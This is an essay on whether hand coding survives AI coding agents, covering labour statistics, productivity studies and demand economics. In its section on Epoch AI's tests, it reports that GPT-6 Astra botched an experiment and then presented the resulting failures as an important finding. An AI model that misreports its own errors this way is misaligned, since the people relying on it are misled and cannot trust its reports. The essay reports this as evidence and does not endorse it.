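# Skilled programming after AI: jobs, pay, and coding as recreation or art

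## Hand coding and why its future is in question

Hand coding means writing the text of a computer program oneself rather than having an AI system generate it. Until a few years ago, nearly all software was written this way, and people who were good at it earned well over twice the typical American wage. AI systems now write much of the world's new code. The most capable are coding agents, which take a description of a goal and plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. Some programmers have concluded that writing code by hand will soon be a pastime. Whether they are right depends on what programmers' daily work involves and how one defines the worth of a skill.

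### What a programmer does

Typing code is one part of making software. People first have to find out what the users need, decide what to build, and design the program's architecture, which is the plan for what parts it will have, what data each part holds and how the parts fit together. Then a person writes the code, tests it, and usually has a colleague read the changes before they go into the shared program. Maintenance continues for as long as anybody uses the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the US government's guide to the occupation, covers most of these tasks and says of these workers that writing code is "not their primary responsibility".

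Hand coding is the writing step. In practice it swallows a good deal of design as well, which a small example shows. Suppose an online shop wants to charge $5 for delivery and nothing on larger orders. A programmer might write this function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) in the language Python:

```
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total >= 50:
        return 0
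    return 5
```

The `>=` in the second line means "greater than or equal to", so an order of exactly $50 ships free. With a plain `>`, that customer would pay $5. Whoever writes the line has to choose between the two, and a careful programmer will ask the shop's owner which is right, and perhaps whether the $50 is counted before or after a discount.

With a coding agent, the programmer instead types a request such as "Add a $5 delivery fee to the checkout, free on orders over $50, and test it." The agent finds the checkout in the shop's existing code, writes a function and connects it, then writes and runs some tests and fixes whatever fails. Read literally, "over $50" means that an order of exactly $50 is charged the fee. If the owner meant "$50 and up", the code is wrong, but the agent's tests may still pass because they are based on the same literal reading. The programmer can catch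 the mistake by reading the line or trying a $50 order in the checkout, or prevent it by wording the request better. Each of these takes some of the knowledge needed to write the function by hand, such as knowing that rules like this tend to go wrong at the boundary.

Tests are still a large part of why agents do so well at code. In *Coding After Coders*, Simon Willison (2026) comments on a New York Times Magazine article for which Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers. Willison repeats a point he had made to Thompson, that programmers have it easy compared with lawyers. An agent can run a program to check whether it works, while no automatic check will find invented material in a legal brief.

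### Assemblers, compilers and libraries

Machines have taken over parts of programming before. Tim O'Reilly recounts in *The End of Programming as We Know It* that the first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation, and their successors entered binary digits by flipping switches. Assembly language let people write short, readable commands, which a program called an assembler translated into machine instructions roughly one for one. A compiler turns a formula or a repeated calculation, written in a language closer to mathematics or English, into the many machine instructions that carry it out.

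John Backus led the IBM team that began building the Fortran language and its compiler in 1954. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that programmers of the time regarded their work as "a complex, creative art" and were convinced that no machine could do it efficiently. They had some evidence for this, since the "automatic programming" systems they knew made a computer run five or ten times slower and lacked the "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user" that enthusiasts had claimed for them. But automating the work could save money, because a computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and programming and debugging together could take three-quarters of the cost of running the machine. The Fortran team thought that if their compiler's programs ran only half as fast as "hand coded" ones, programmers might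 well reject it.

"Hand coded" there means written at the level of the machine's own instructions. In the vocabulary of 1954, writing Fortran was automatic programming, while writing Python today counts as coding by hand. The phrase has always referred to the work that the newest tool does not yet do, and some of the pride in hand coding has always been attached to that work too. Backus (1976) described programmers of the 1950s who saw themselves as a priesthood, and cited a 1954 paper reporting that many professional users opposed even decimal numbers.

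Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, cut the writing further, since a programmer can use someone else's function instead of writing one. Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, writes in Communications of the ACM's *The Last Solo Programmers* that editing programs of the 1990s began to fill in the standard opening lines of a program. After 2000, programmers could copy solutions from the website Stack Overflow, and some did so without understanding them. He thinks each step took programmers further from the principles of the language they were using. O'Reilly is more optimistic about the same history, because old skills became less essential each time and the number of programmers grew. He expects AI to follow the pattern.

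The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a request to an agent determines much less of what a program will do than Fortran code did. A Fortran programmer had no need to read the machine instructions, because mistakes in the program's behaviour were nearly always mistakes in the Fortran code. A request to an agent doesn't specify how to treat the $50 order or hundreds of similar cases, and the same request made twice may produce two different programs. The code is still the only full statement of what the software does, but the person responsible for it may never read it.

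Some programmers already don't write code by hand. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an AI agent meant to act as a kind of digital employee. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he previously spent 13 years building a company that made PDF software. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he describes running between four and ten agents at once. He had one of them convert part of an existing program into another programming language from a single typed instruction. It ran for about six hours, and he had to fix one small detail afterwards. Automated attempts at a similar conversion four or five months earlier had all failed.

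The blog post *Read the code* (2026) quotes Steinberger's admission that "most code I don't read", but its writer reads everything AI produces for him, sometimes edits it, and finds that skimming takes hardly any time. Reading everything is easier with one agent than with ten. Ryan Dahl, who created the widely used programming system Node.js, goes further than Steinberger. In a passage quoted in Ball's *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?*, Dahl declares that the era of humans writing code is over, but adds that software engineers still have work to do.

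### Two occupations with diverging figures

Dahl's distinction between writing code and doing software work roughly matches one in US statistics, which count software developers and computer programmers separately, although the terms are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. Software developers design and build software. Computer programmers mainly write and test code, and they "work from specifications drawn up by software and web developers or other individuals", according to the *Computer Programmers* page of O*NET OnLine, a government-sponsored database of occupations.

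| | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,717,800 (2025) | 121,200 (2024) |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $135,980 | $100,390 |
| Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6% |

The projections for developers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, and those for programmers come from its *Computer Programmers*. For 2025–35, the Bureau expects developers' jobs to grow by 10 per cent. It gives automation, including AI, as a reason for the fall in programmers' jobs, but it also expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to other workers, such as developers, which accounts for part of the decline.

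Most developers must write a good deal of code themselves, whatever their primary responsibility is. There are about fourteen developers for every programmer, and 121,200 programmers could not plausibly write everything that 1.7 million developers design. The table therefore doesn't compare people who write code with people who don't. The programmer figures describe the market for coding that involves little design work, which is small and, on the Bureau's projection, shrinking. A news story about "programmers" could mean either group, though the figures for the two point in opposite directions.

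### The knitting prediction

In a February 2026 interview, Lex Fridman asked Steinberger whether AI would completely replace human programmers. Steinberger answered that things were definitely going in that direction. He said the art of programming would stay, but "it's gonna be like knitting", something people do "because they like it, not because it makes any sense".

This claim covers only programming, which Steinberger called just one part of building products. He did not think agents would fully replace deciding what to build, how it should feel to use, or what its architecture should be. He expected software developers' very high salaries to disappear, because he attributed them to a shortage of people able to build things, but he also expected plenty of demand for people who understand how to build. His view is compatible with advising a student to go into software. Fridman, who said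 he thought of himself as a programmer, found the change painful, and Steinberger agreed that it was fine to mourn the craft.

Steinberger is well informed but hardly neutral. Fridman asked him in the same conversation about offers from large companies, and on 15 February Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that he was joining OpenAI, which sells a coding agent. His working life is also unusual. He starts new projects alone, for fun, so he can leave code unread more safely than a team that looks after a bank's payment system.

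Worry about the future of hand coding predates coding agents. James Somers wrote about the waning of the coder's craft in The New Yorker in 2023, when the model in question was GPT-4. In *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, a short note named after the essay, Willison found it more nuanced than its headline and quoted Somers's description of programmers as people who "can endure an endless parade of tedious obstacles". This gave Willison hope, since AI might spare beginners the frustration and bring more of them into programming. It can also hurt existing programmers if employers were paying them for their patience, because a machine that does not tire makes patience much less scarce.

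Another blog post, *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, argues that AI seems to be replacing libraries more than the main body of a program. Programmers who once looked for a library with the right function can now have AI write the function they need. But people maintain and improve libraries over the years, and it isn't clear that anyone will do the same for a function that AI wrote on request.

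### Three things a skill can be worth

The comparison with knitting works only if "worth" can mean more than one thing. Hand knitting is a poor way to make a living and a popular way to spend an evening. For coding it helps to keep apart three kinds of value:

- Wage value is what an employer or client will pay for a person's coding.
- Process value is what coding is worth to the person doing it, apart from the result.
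- Audience value is what others gain from code, or pay for it, because a person wrote it.

The wage value of hand coding depends on what it would cost the employer to get the same result another way. A function that takes an hour to write by hand costs about $64 at the median hourly pay of $64.44 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives for developers, quality analysts and testers together. Suppose that an agent produces an equally good function for $1 and that a person on the same pay spends ten minutes checking it, which adds about $11. An employer who cares only about the result then has no reason to pay more than about $12 for the handwritten version. The $1 and the ten minutes are invented, and the agent would no longer save money if checking took an hour and a half. But the example shows that the price of a task can fall sharply while the person checking the work may earn as much per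 hour as before.

That arithmetic does not apply to process value. A cheaper way of getting the function does not provide the hour of absorbed work that writing it by hand does. An Apple engineer, speaking anonymously in Thompson's article, called coding fun and fulfilling and said that having the computer do it "strips you of that". Steinberger partly disagrees, saying he reaches a similar state of flow when working with agents. If many programmers find the same, hand coding will not be the only way to get that pleasure. For some people, more than pleasure is involved. Dash (2026) argues that coders are used to learning new skills, but that this change is harder because it comes close to their identity and sense of self-worth.

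The wage value and process value of hand coding are distinct, but the first has supported the second. For decades, programmers who loved the work could do it for pay, and that paid time gave them the practice that made it enjoyable. If hand coding stops earning a wage, they will have to choose it over other ways to spend their evenings and weekends.

Audience value depends on whether people care who made the thing. Many people do care who wrote what they read, including Steinberger. He told Fridman that he writes his blog by hand, would rather read someone's broken English than polished AI text, and sees "value in the rough parts of an actual human". He doesn't feel that way about code. He said he raves about AI for anything that is code but is "allergic if it's stories". One reason may be that a reader sees the sentences themselves, while the user of a program sees only what it does. Any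 audience for handwritten code must come mostly from the small group of people who can read it.

So when wage value falls, the other two may hold up, but this isn't guaranteed. In the 1920s, as Baquero notes, schools in the United States and elsewhere trained more than 20,000 comptometer operators a year. The comptometer was a mechanical calculator on which the operator pressed several keys at once, and a skilled operator could add up a list of expenses faster than anybody can on a modern keypad. The skill was difficult to learn and is now lost. Hardly anyone took it up as a hobby when the paid work disappeared. One plausible reason is that it produced only totals, rather than something to keep or wear, as knitting does.

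## How much of a programmer's work AI takes over

A comptometer operator's job was nearly all addition, so little of it was left once computers did the adding. Coding makes up a smaller share of a programmer's job than addition did of the operator's. AI now writes most new code at several large technology companies, but researchers who measure programmers' output have found much smaller changes than that share might suggest.

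### What the percentages count

Most figures for AI's share of new code come from the companies themselves. In the table below, Google's are from *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (The Decoder), Microsoft's from *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (TechSpot), and Snap's from *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). The Anthropic figure is from a headline reproduced in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026).

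| Company | What the figure covers | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code | 25% | October 2024 |
| Google | New code | 50% | Autumn 2025 |
| Google | New code | 75% | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Code in some projects | 20–30% | April 2025 |
| Snap | New code | 65% | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | New code | Over 90% | November 2026 |

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, so they benefit from high figures. Google has also not explained whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or whole changes, which matters because AI's changes tend to be longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where the median change labelled as AI's was 66 lines long, compared with 41 for other changes. If AI and people each made half of the changes at those sizes, AI would account for 62 per cent of the lines.

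A count of lines also leaves out the work of deciding what the code should do. In the example of the online shop's delivery fee, a programmer who asks the owner about the $50 order, describes the rule to an agent and then corrects one character in the function has done most of the thinking while writing almost none of the code.

A more useful measure is how often a change needs a person at all. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which accompanied a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It reported that humans remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work. According to Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves about 12 per cent that did not. This is compatible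 with the 75 per cent in the table, since AI can write nearly every line of a change that a person steers.

Outside the big technology companies, people still write a lot of code by hand. In December, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reported the results of a survey of IT workers in Europe by the job-board network DevITJobs, which received 15,729 responses. Of the respondents, 94 per cent said their workplace already used AI tools. A small majority still wrote most of their code themselves, while 45 per cent wrote half or less, including 16 per cent who wrote less than a tenth. Just 4 per cent trusted AI's code completely, and 59 per cent said they always verified it. These numbers are rough, because respondents estimated their own habits and people who answer a job board's survey may differ from other developers, but they make it unlikely that hand coding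 at work has already disappeared.

### Why coding ten times faster doesn't mean working ten times faster

Suppose that coding takes up a share s of a programmer's working time and that AI makes it k times faster. The other work still takes 1 − s of the original time, and the coding now takes s/k. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Splitting a calculation among more processors speeds up only the parts that can run at the same time, so the remaining parts limit the total speedup.

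If a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 30 per cent of that time coding (s = 0.3), 12 hours go to coding and 28 to other work, such as talking to users, design, reviewing colleagues' changes and meetings. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the 12 hours become 1.2 and the week's work takes 29.2 hours, a speed-up of 40/29.2, or about 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the other 28 hours would remain, and the speed-up would be only 40/28, or about 1.43.

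The 30 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same tool would make somebody who codes for 80 per cent of the week about 3.6 times faster overall. This may be why reports of huge gains often come from people who spend an unusually large share of their time coding. For example, The Decoder reported that Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. A migration moves an existing program to a new language or system, so the team already knows what the program should do, and most of the work is changing the code.

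Time spent checking the AI's code reduces the speed-up. If the programmer with the 40-hour week spends four extra hours reading and testing that code, the speed-up falls from 1.37 to about 1.2, and at 10.8 extra hours it disappears. If there is no extra checking and agents also halve the 28 hours of other work, the week's work takes 15.2 hours and the speed-up is 2.6. Improving the AI from ten times faster at coding to a hundred times faster would raise the speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.42. Once coding is quick, nearly all the remaining gains depend on whether agents can do the other tasks too.

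The formula assumes that the programmer does the same mix of work as before and waits while the agent runs. In practice, a person can run several agents at once or go to a meeting while one works. When code is quick to produce, a team can also build two versions of a feature and try both, where it might once have argued about which to build. The formula is therefore better for seeing where the time goes than for predicting a company's output.

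### One company's attempt to double its output

He and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford, studied this at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes for a shared program, and merging it makes those changes part of the program. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

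The company roughly met its target. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Judging by that share alone, one might have expected output to rise tenfold.

AI's contribution to the doubling is harder to measure. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a busy season. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and grew further as they used it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of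 the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through automated reviewers that checked everyone's code, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

There is little sign that the engineers split their work into smaller pull requests to hit the target, although they knew management was counting pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But longer pull requests aren't necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues could not measure what the added code accomplished.

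The gains also varied with the age of the code and the developer's role. In repositories (stores of program code) created since 2022, developers' output rose by about 44 per cent when they adopted AI. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI may have helped less there because old programs tend to contain many decisions that nobody wrote down, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology. Junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts. Managers gained most, about 86 per cent, probably because many had been writing little code and AI let them contribute again.

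Review is where the formula's "everything else" caught up with the company. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes the same shift in her own team, where the slow part of shipping software moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The company He and colleagues studied dealt with this mainly by having people check less:

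| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, before and after. The company did not undo a larger share of changes, and shortly after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It can't rule out slower damage, such as code that works today but nobody will understand well enough to change in three years.

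These results may not hold elsewhere, because they come from a single, enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an average. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but developers chose how much AI to use, and productive people may have more work to give an agent. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, still less than a tenth of the median American developer's pay.

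### From more code to more software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared several generations of AI coding tools and also measured releases, the versions of a program that its makers publish for people to use. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

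These numbers are about what the bottleneck formula would predict. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and releases come out 1.3 times faster, then s, coding's original share of the work of getting a release out, would be about 0.36. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, since more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding and 180 per cent was the largest effect, but the formula can explain the size of the gap between the two speedups. The downloads raise the separate question of whether people want all the extra software.

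Earlier experiments found everything from large gains to a loss, and differences in the kind of work explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. Such tasks are nearly all coding, because the decisions have already been made. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most.

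The best-known evidence of AI slowing programmers down comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects (programs whose code anybody can read) that they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, many developers did not want to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In early 2026 METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data were a poor guide to how much.

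The original trial's finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better. After finishing, they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them slower. In the DevITJobs survey, 91 per cent reported productivity gains from AI, and nearly half of those asked put their own gain at 50 per cent or more. Some of them are surely right, but the trial's result is a reason not to rely on their estimates alone.

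### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

The studies so far mostly concern code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on other parts of a skilled job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its own employees regularly perform, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. If a model met all the requirements for a task, Epoch could safely hand that task over.

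In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure because a person would still have to find and fix each mistake. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment.

While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An automatic test that checks whether a program runs would not catch this, because a program can run without errors and still carry out a badly designed experiment.

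Epoch ran another round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a concern because companies might use them to review code.

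Epoch does research, so its tasks only partly resemble a software team's. Still, the scores suggest why AI can improve quickly with little visible effect on jobs for a while. An agent that meets 82 per cent of a task's requirements saves some time, but a person has to stay in charge of the task until the agent meets 100 per cent. Agents have already reached that point with one simple task, making a basic chart. Epoch dropped it from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

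### Deciding, executing and delivering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI has changed programmers' work so much without replacing programmers by describing software development, and much other office work, as a sandwich with three layers: decide, execute and deliver. AI compresses the middle layer. The outer layers, they argue, resist automation, and better AI alone will not change that. Deciding would include finding out what users need and choosing what to build, and delivering would include getting a program reviewed, released and into reliable use. They cite Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who said that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the 90 per cent of the work needed to turn it into a finished product. They think this also helps explain why companies so often blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

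The argument fits the evidence on output fairly well, but it dates from June 2026, several model generations ago, and agents have since done some work in the outer layers.

Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe a case at Google in which they left an agent running unattended for 11 hours on a program of about 205,000 lines, with instructions to find and fix whatever was making it slow. Google's engineers rejected four of its changes and accepted two, which cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 per cent and made the program load 21 per cent faster. The agent made modest decisions about where the problems were and which to fix, but people chose speed as the goal, wrote the instructions and decided what would ship. Google is promoting its own product here, though the four rejections make the account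 more believable.

Agents now do more of the work of delivering software. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed more pull requests than people did, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically. Some users think the models can take on more of the work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and in September described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Epoch's results for the same model are a reason for caution.

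Whether the outer layers, deciding and delivering, stay hard to automate depends on why they are hard to automate now. Agents may not be good enough at them yet. Epoch's tests support this explanation, and if it is the only reason, better models will take over these layers as they took over coding. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim, that better models won't be enough, needs a different reason.

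Accountability is the most obvious candidate for work that AI can't take over. When a bank's payment system fails, its customers want somebody who can be made to explain, pay or resign, and an AI system cannot fill that role however good its code is. Similarly, a shop's owner decides whether an order of exactly $50 ships free, because it is the owner's money. An AI agent might guess the answer from past sales, or remember to ask, but it has no authority to decide unless the owner grants it.

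I think both reasons are real, but accountability protects less work than it seems to. A person can be responsible for code without reading it, and the approvals without comment suggest that many reviewers already come close to doing this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software has very few regulatory barriers, so a company can usually decide how much human checking to require. The company in He and colleagues' study required less when checking became inconvenient. Accountability may guarantee that a person signs off on each product, but that person could sign off on five times as much code as before. People seem to spend most of their remaining hours on deciding and delivering because they are better at it than agents, and that advantage is shrinking.

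Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about software engineers, their argument gives little reason to expect hand coding to last, because it belongs to the part of the work that AI reduces. Part of the knowledge behind hand coding may still be needed, as it was when Google's engineers judged the agent's changes.

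## When cheaper software means more programmers, and when fewer

When programmers get more done, a team can make the same software with fewer people, or keep everyone and make more. Across a whole economy, the outcome depends largely on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Programming jobs disappear if people buy only a little more, but can grow if they buy a great deal more, even though each piece of software takes less work.

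### Productivity, price and jobs

Economists measure how customers respond to a price change with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen used it to work out when automation adds jobs to an industry.

Suppose that every worker becomes A times as productive while wages stay the same. Each unit of output now needs 1/A as much labour, so it costs 1/A as much to make, and competition between sellers brings the price down to match. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy A^e times as much. Employment is the quantity made divided by the output per worker, so it changes by a factor of

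A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

When productivity doubles (A = 2), the price halves, and the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

Customers buy more software in all three rows, so a boom in software doesn't by itself show that programmers will keep their jobs. Jobs grow only if the elasticity (e) is above 1, meaning that customers spend more on software in total. Faster progress magnifies the effect in either direction. If productivity rises tenfold, employment falls to 32% of its old level when e is 0.5 and more than triples when e is 1.5.

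The formula relies on strong assumptions, including that software companies pass their savings on to customers and that programmers' wages stay fixed. A company with few rivals can keep its old price and take the savings as profit, so its customers have no reason to buy more. If a boom pushes up programmers' pay, software prices fall less and fewer new jobs appear.

The formula also treats labour as the only cost. Suppose wages make up half the price of a program, and the other half goes on costs such as servers and advertising, which AI doesn't reduce. Doubling the programmers' productivity then cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1.54 times as much and employment falls to 0.77 of its old level. Jobs would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4. Finally, the formula assumes that every unit of software needs some human labour, which may not stay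 true.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticity can change a lot over an industry's life. Bessen fitted a model of demand to long runs of American data and estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making it took roughly three times as much labour. Employment in the industry kept growing for decades and then collapsed. The number of production workers making broadwoven cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. In steel, it fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Imports explain some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s,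 but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

His explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for cloth to make a first set of clothes, but will only hang cloth curtains once cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most uses are not worth the money, so a price cut makes many more of them worthwhile. Once cloth is very cheap, people already have nearly all they want.

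A simple version of the model has many uses of low value and steadily fewer of high value (an exponential distribution). The elasticity then equals the price divided by the average value of a use. As productivity grows and the price keeps halving, employment rises and then falls:

| Price ÷ average value of a use (= elasticity) | Share of uses worth paying for | Employment, relative to its peak |
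|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.53 |

In this example, employment peaks when customers are paying for only 37 per cent of the possible uses. That percentage depends on the choice of distribution, and Bessen's own estimates use a different one, the lognormal. But jobs can start to disappear while most needs are still unmet, so a long list of useful programs that nobody has written yet is weaker evidence for job growth than it seems.

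### How elastic is demand for software?

Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic and think demand for code is nowhere near a ceiling. They contrast it with food. People can't eat much more than they already do, so farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs. The amount of software produced, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. These figures are good evidence that people keep finding uses for software, but they don't show how much of the growth came from falling prices, which is what elasticity measures.

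The best figures come from Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. He estimates that the real output of American software has grown by about 9.3 per cent a year. Output per developer grew more slowly, by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, so the number of developers rose. Over the whole period, output grew a little over twice as fast as output per developer. If falling costs were the only reason demand grew, that ratio would be the elasticity of demand.

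Smartphones, faster internet connections and rising incomes would have increased demand for software even if prices had not changed, so the true elasticity is probably lower, and nobody can tell from these totals whether it is above 1. Bessen argues that output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025 without reducing employment, so a further 50 per cent from AI is unlikely to reduce it. That is reasonable if the 50 per cent gain is spread over years, but less reassuring if agents bring a much larger gain in a short time, because other sources of demand would have less time to grow.

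Other evidence is scarce. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) had the company's model GPT-5.4 estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy within two or three years of a 10 per cent price cut. The model ranked demand for software developers' output among the most elastic of more than 900 occupations. Richmond describes the estimates as rough, and they are the model's guesses rather than measurements of what customers did. In the same month, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gave software developers as an example of jobs likely to "reorganize", a group it defines as jobs for which demand is not elastic enough to absorb the productivity gains. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's estimate for developers.

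Whether cheaper software means more programmers probably depends on the kind of software. Narayanan and Kapoor note that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of people's attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the number of new apps on four major marketplaces rose moderately, but people's total use of apps did not rise.

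Employers' decisions so far give the optimists only limited support. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that adopting the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut companies' technical hiring by 29 per cent but left their headcount unchanged after a year. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that growth in coders' employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT appeared.

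### The Jevons paradox

People who expect more programming jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* recounts how Britain's coal consumption soared after its steam engines came to burn less coal for the same work, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. They argue that AI likewise lowers the cost of turning an idea into working software, so demand for software will grow enough to keep developers busy.

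In this comparison, coal stands for developers' labour and the work done by steam engines for software. Coal consumption could rise only because demand for steam power was elastic enough. An argument that AI will lead to more software is therefore not enough to show that it will lead to more work for developers. For this reason, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the paradox as a rough guide and leaves open whether demand for software will grow more than in proportion to the fall in costs.

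In *Do programmers have a future?*, Reuven Lerner (2026) gives a more concrete account of where new demand might come from. Lerner, who sells courses in Python, accepts that a task that took 500 developers may now take 50, or even 10, and doubts that the lost jobs at large software companies will return soon. But he expects organisations of every size to replace mass-produced programs, which have far more features than they need, with custom software. Each would then need a programmer at least part-time, just as a company needs someone to maintain its building. If 50 developers can do the work of 500, demand for software would have to grow more than tenfold before the number of jobs rose. That could happen if small organisations that have never had custom software all started using it, but Lerner doesn't estimate how many would.

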